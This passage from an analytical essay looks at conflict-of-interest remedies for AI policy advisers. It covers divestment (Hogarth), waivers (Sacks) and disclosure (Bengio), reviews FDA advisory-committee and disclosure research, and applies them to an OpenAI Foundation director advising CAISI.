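In June 2023 the UK government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute. Foundation models are general-purpose AI systems trained on very large amounts of data. Hogarth already owned shares in companies that the taskforce might test or hire. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government promised that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, but it did not name the companies.

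*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, last updated in February 2025 by the UK government department that ran the taskforce, names the four of his investments that fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold the first three. He also sold his stake in Faculty, another AI company, although the department did not consider it within scope.

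Hogarth and the department based the sale price of his shares on their value when he became chair, not when he sold them. If a stake was worth £1 million in June 2023 and £3 million when he found a buyer, he would receive £1 million. At the market price, he would have gained £2 million while he was already shaping government policy on AI. That prospect might have given him a reason to sell slowly, or to favour a company until the sale went through.

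Hogarth kept his Stability AI shares but "made arrangements" to receive no personal financial gain from them. The department did not describe the arrangements, and it did not publish the value of any of his stakes, the buyers' names or the dates of the sales. Outsiders therefore know the pricing rule but cannot check how he applied it.

Selling the shares did not remove all of his conflicts. Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, the venture capital firm he had founded, and a director of several startups. He therefore also agreed to:

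- stay out of government purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest;
- stay out of Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope;
- keep non-public information from his government role away from his outside interests.

Minority passive investments through collective funds were also exempt, so he could still have had a small indirect interest in an AI company. The department had to judge which of his other investments were relevant to an institute whose work was still changing, so it had promised regular checks.

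Divestment was a good remedy for Hogarth because his most obvious conflict came from holdings he could sell. It did not prove that he was impartial, but it removed the best reason to suspect he wasn't, and the country kept an experienced chair.

Divestment would do almost nothing for Christiano, who has no OpenAI shares. The interest that the law attributes to him is the Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group. He cannot sell that stake, and the Foundation is very unlikely to sell it to resolve a part-time government adviser's conflict of interest. He can get rid of the interest only by ceasing to be a director.

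### Waivers: David Sacks

A waiver lets an official keep a financial interest and work on matters that affect it. The best-known recipient in AI policy is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He served as a special government employee and remained a partner at his firm, Craft Ventures. NOTUS counted only four other officials who had received conflict waivers from the White House in Trump's second term. One was Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI.

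The White House's cryptocurrency waiver for Sacks is dated 5 March 2025. By then, he and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related assets, including at least $85 million of his own. But he still had investments in private cryptocurrency companies, and such investments are hard to sell. According to Fortune (2025), the companies included BitGo, which stores digital assets for customers (about 2.5% of his total assets), and Lightning Labs, which develops Bitcoin software (1.1%).

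The White House accepted that Sacks's work could change the value of these investments. It reasoned that the private holdings made up less than 3.8% of his investment assets and were therefore "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of his service. Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted this reasoning in a letter to OGE that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published that May.

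OGE's regulations let an agency compare an interest with the official's total assets, so the method was legitimate. But they also let it consider the interest's dollar value, which a small percentage can obscure. For someone with $1 billion in investments, 3.8% is $38 million, an amount most people would find hard to ignore. Warren asked OGE for the total value of Sacks's assets. She pointed out that nobody outside the government could check the waiver's figures because his financial disclosure form was not public.

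In June 2025, the White House published a second memo, on Sacks's AI investments. Axios (2025) reported that he was selling his holdings in companies such as xAI and Meta. The White House concluded, as it had with cryptocurrency, that his remaining holdings were too small a part of his wealth to influence him, according to *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a New York Times investigation.

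Public documents showed that Sacks and Craft Ventures still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report. The number somewhat overstates the problem, because by 2025 many software startups could claim a tie to AI. Recusal would have been impractical, because an AI adviser who stayed out of every matter that affected 400 technology companies would have had very little to advise on.

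Kathleen Clark, a law professor who specialises in government ethics, called the documents "sham ethics waivers". She argued that they lacked a rigorous, objective analysis of whether the public would benefit. She also compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance, because they permitted conduct that the criminal conflict-of-interest law would ordinarily forbid. Every section 208 waiver does that, so her criticism of the analysis is the stronger point.

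Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He also emphasised that OGE had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. His point about the money is fair, but his claim about OGE is harder to reconcile with the cryptocurrency waiver as Warren quotes it. The White House wrote there that it had consulted OGE but that the decision was ultimately "within the sound discretion of the agency", meaning the White House itself. Trump had also recently dismissed OGE's director, and Warren could not tell whether the consultation came before or after the dismissal.

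In a September 2025 letter, Senator Warren and colleagues also asked Sacks how many days he had worked (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). Sacks had announced in 2024 that he would divide his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley. Half a normal working year is about 130 days, the annual limit for a special government employee, so his plan left him almost no margin.

It is very difficult to establish whether Sacks's investments affected his advice. In December 2025 he helped shape an executive order against state AI laws, which could benefit many companies in Craft Ventures' portfolio. But OpenAI, Google and other investors had lobbied for the same policy, and a sincere opponent of regulation with no investments might have recommended it too. By July 2026 Sacks had left the post and was co-chairing the president's council of science advisers, according to *AI Villains and the Trump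 Administration* (2026), a critical profile by the campaign group Revolving Door Project. Craft had also exited its investment in BitGo.

Sacks's waivers would be a poor precedent for Christiano. The White House compared Sacks's holdings with his total wealth, but the Foundation's stake is not part of Christiano's wealth. A government lawyer could argue that the stake was unlikely to influence him because he gains nothing personally when it rises in value. But the rule on imputed interests covers directors even when they gain nothing personally, so that argument would defeat the rule. A waiver also could not reassure a rival developer that had to show its unreleased model to an OpenAI Foundation director.

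### Disclosure: Yoshua Bengio

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and joint winner of the 2018 Turing Award, chaired the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned. He also sits on the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Two organisations he founded have received British money. These ties are public, but there is little public information about how the government managed them.

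In *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) examined the arrangement using contract notices and ministers' answers in the House of Lords. He criticises how governments oversee overlapping appointments, but describes his points as questions for the institutions, "not allegations against the scientist".

In April 2025, the government published a notice that it would pay Mila, the AI institute Bengio founded in Quebec, £720,000 under a contract that nobody else could bid for. The first reason it gave was Mila's "unique relationship" with him as chair of the report. This made practical sense because Bengio needed staff to research and write the report under his direction, and Mila could hire them. But it also meant that Bengio's public appointment was the main reason for paying an institute he had founded.

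The Procurement Act 2023 requires officials to assess conflicts of interest before they award such a contract, and they did. A member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish the assessment or a summary. A minister replied that the Act requires only confirmation that an assessment took place, which the government had given. The minister did not say whether the government would publish a summary. The public therefore does not know which of Bengio's roles officials considered or what they decided.

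Bengio's role in the Alignment Project is a closer parallel to Christiano's case, because he advises a programme that funds his own work. The government named him to the programme's advisory board in July 2025. By February 2026 the programme had £27 million from government, industry and philanthropists, and was funding 60 research projects. Bengio leads one of them at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. The government announced this project publicly and described LawZero as Bengio's.

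In October 2026 a peer asked the government in the Lords what part the advisory board had in funding decisions, what interests its members had declared, who had recused themselves and how much LawZero had received. The government replied that LawZero's grant was worth up to £697,756 over 21 months, for staff costs and overheads. It said the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". It did not answer the questions about declarations and recusals.

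The statement about grant selection is a substantial defence because, if it is accurate, Bengio could not have voted for his own grant. But the board's advisers also "guide the direction and research focus" of the programme, and someone who helps set a fund's priorities can make his own proposal more likely to succeed without seeing the applications. Kahl notes that the government published the first call for proposals on the day it announced the board. The advisers may therefore have had no influence over that call, unless officials consulted them beforehand.

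Kahl argues more broadly that each institution checks only its own decision. Procurement officials assess a contract, a grant panel assesses applications and an appointments panel assesses a candidate, possibly without anyone considering how the roles interact. He proposes that each institution consider an expert's other roles where they affect the work it is assigning, and not assume that someone else has done so. This modest proposal would also help with Christiano, since neither CAISI nor the OpenAI Foundation has explained how it considered his duties to the other.

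He gives the United Nations' scientific panel on AI as a better example. Bengio became its co-chair in March 2026. The UN nominated the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants. It assessed candidates' declarations of interests before making the nominations, and agreed on recusals and other measures where necessary.

The British government itself also disclosed more about Hogarth's arrangements than about Bengio's. It published the names of the companies, the pricing rule and the matters Hogarth would avoid, but for Bengio it confirmed only that an assessment existed and ignored a direct question about recusal. Hogarth was a public appointee under a code of conduct that required him to declare his interests, which may explain the difference. But a short summary of Bengio's arrangements would have taken the government little effort and might have shown that there was nothing to worry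 about.

### Conflicts and votes on FDA committees

FDA advisory committees are useful for studying conflicts of interest because many experts vote publicly on the same question, and the agency has published their financial ties to drug companies. Researchers can therefore compare the votes of members who heard the same evidence but had different ties.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Peter Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict, but only 1% of committee members recused themselves. Members with some kinds of conflict were slightly more likely to vote in a drug's favour. Excluding everyone with a conflict from the count would not have changed the majority at any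 meeting.

In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) reached a more worrying result from a much larger dataset. She analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011, and separated members with ties only to the drug's sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors. She reported her results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a favourable vote for members with a tie to the odds for members without one. The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of a favourable vote.

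| Member's tie | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | Probability, if members without ties vote in favour half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Any financial tie to the sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Ties to both the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| Place on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

The last column is illustrative and calculated from Pham-Kanter's odds ratios. The result for advisory boards is the most relevant to AI companies, because these members had an ongoing role at one company, much as a director or observer does. It is also the easiest to misread, because drug companies may invite experts who already think well of their products. The appointment would then result from a favourable opinion rather than cause it. Pham-Kanter could not assign board seats at random, so she could not tell which explanation was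 correct.

For an agency choosing advisers, it matters less than it might seem whether a drug's sponsor changed experts' minds or picked experts who already liked the drug. A committee full of such experts would be unbalanced either way.

The two studies are compatible. A conflict can influence individual votes without changing the result, because committees are fairly large and many votes are not close. Pham-Kanter also had enough data to examine exclusive ties separately, and they had a stronger effect than mixed ones. Neither study measured what conflicted members did before the vote, when a persuasive expert might have influenced colleagues without conflicts. Excluding the expert's vote afterwards would not remove that influence.

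### Experiments on disclosure

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can do harm, even though people might be expected to ignore information they do not need. About 150 students took part in a game in which "estimators" guessed the value of jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, but received a suggestion from an "adviser" who could examine it more closely.

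The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimator guessed accurately. They paid others more when the estimator guessed high, which gave those advisers a conflict of interest. In some of the conflicted pairs, the estimator learned how the adviser was paid.

Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a conflict disclosed to the estimators about $24. Estimators discounted the advice when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Disclosure therefore made their guesses worse and earned the advisers more money.

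Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, and they may feel less obliged to be fair once they have warned people.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, reports further support for both explanations. It also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side was a partial remedy. A second opinion helps people judge how large an adviser's bias is, which they cannot learn from being told that the adviser has a conflict.

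In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain ran six experiments and found that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest could reduce people's trust in the advice while making them feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private.

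In four experiments reported in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to avoid it if they would have to disclose it, and their advice improved. Disclosure may therefore work better by deterring advisers from accepting conflicts than by warning the people they advise. The original result holds mainly where an adviser cannot avoid the conflict and the person being advised has no other source of advice.

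### A single adviser on a company board

These findings apply only partly to Christiano. The FDA studies mostly concern experts with financial ties who voted on products, while he has no shares in OpenAI and does not vote at CAISI. The participants in the coin experiments were mostly anonymous and had no professional reputation to protect. Christiano has published his views on AI risk for years, and other researchers would notice if he suddenly became much less worried about OpenAI's models than about its competitors'.

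In another respect, his position is worse than an FDA committee member's. Lurie and colleagues' most reassuring finding, that the majority never changed, depends on enough other people voting. CAISI may have only one or two people with Christiano's knowledge of a particular risk, and a manager who asks for his opinion may simply follow it. His advice would also be private, so no researcher could compare it with his colleagues' as Pham-Kanter compared votes.

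The distinction between exclusive and mixed ties supports the breadth of Christiano's recusal. He has a seat at one developer and no known role at its rivals, and exclusive ties of this kind were associated with more favourable votes. An adviser with similar roles at several developers might be more balanced, but the arrangement is impractical because it would expose the adviser to several competitors' secrets and, at board level, could break the antitrust rule on shared directors.

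The experiments suggest that it would be a mistake for Christiano to just announce his OpenAI role to colleagues at CAISI and then comment on evaluations. Some would discount his advice too little, and others might hesitate to disagree with him in case it looked like an accusation of bias. If the Commerce Department needed his help on an excluded matter, its ethics office, rather than Christiano, should explain the conflict, and a second expert without ties to any developer should give a separate opinion. Members of the SSC could similarly ask for an outside view of any CAISI finding that Christiano had helped them interpret.

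These studies give good reasons to doubt that disclosure alone is enough, and some reason to think that people with a role at a single company tend to judge its products more favourably. But none of them tested recusal, so they cannot show how much bias it prevents. The comparison below therefore rests partly on the cases and partly on judgement.

| Remedy | Independence | Lost expertise | What the public can check |
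|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal | Good for the excluded work if the official keeps to it; his outside role and existing knowledge remain | His advice on the excluded work, which for Christiano includes every model evaluation | Often only the promise; colleagues have to notice a breach |
| Resignation | Strongest, though old loyalties and confidential knowledge remain | Everything he contributed to the organisation he leaves | Easily checked from a list of members or staff |
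| Divestment | Strong against a personal financial motive; no help with a board seat | Very little | Company names and terms if the government publishes them, as it did for Hogarth; rarely the amounts |
| Waiver | Weak, because the official works on the matter and keeps the interest | None | The government's reasoning, but not always the figures behind it |
| Disclosure | Weak on its own, although it may deter people from accepting a conflict | None, unless it deters a good candidate | The outside role, but often not how the institution dealt with it |
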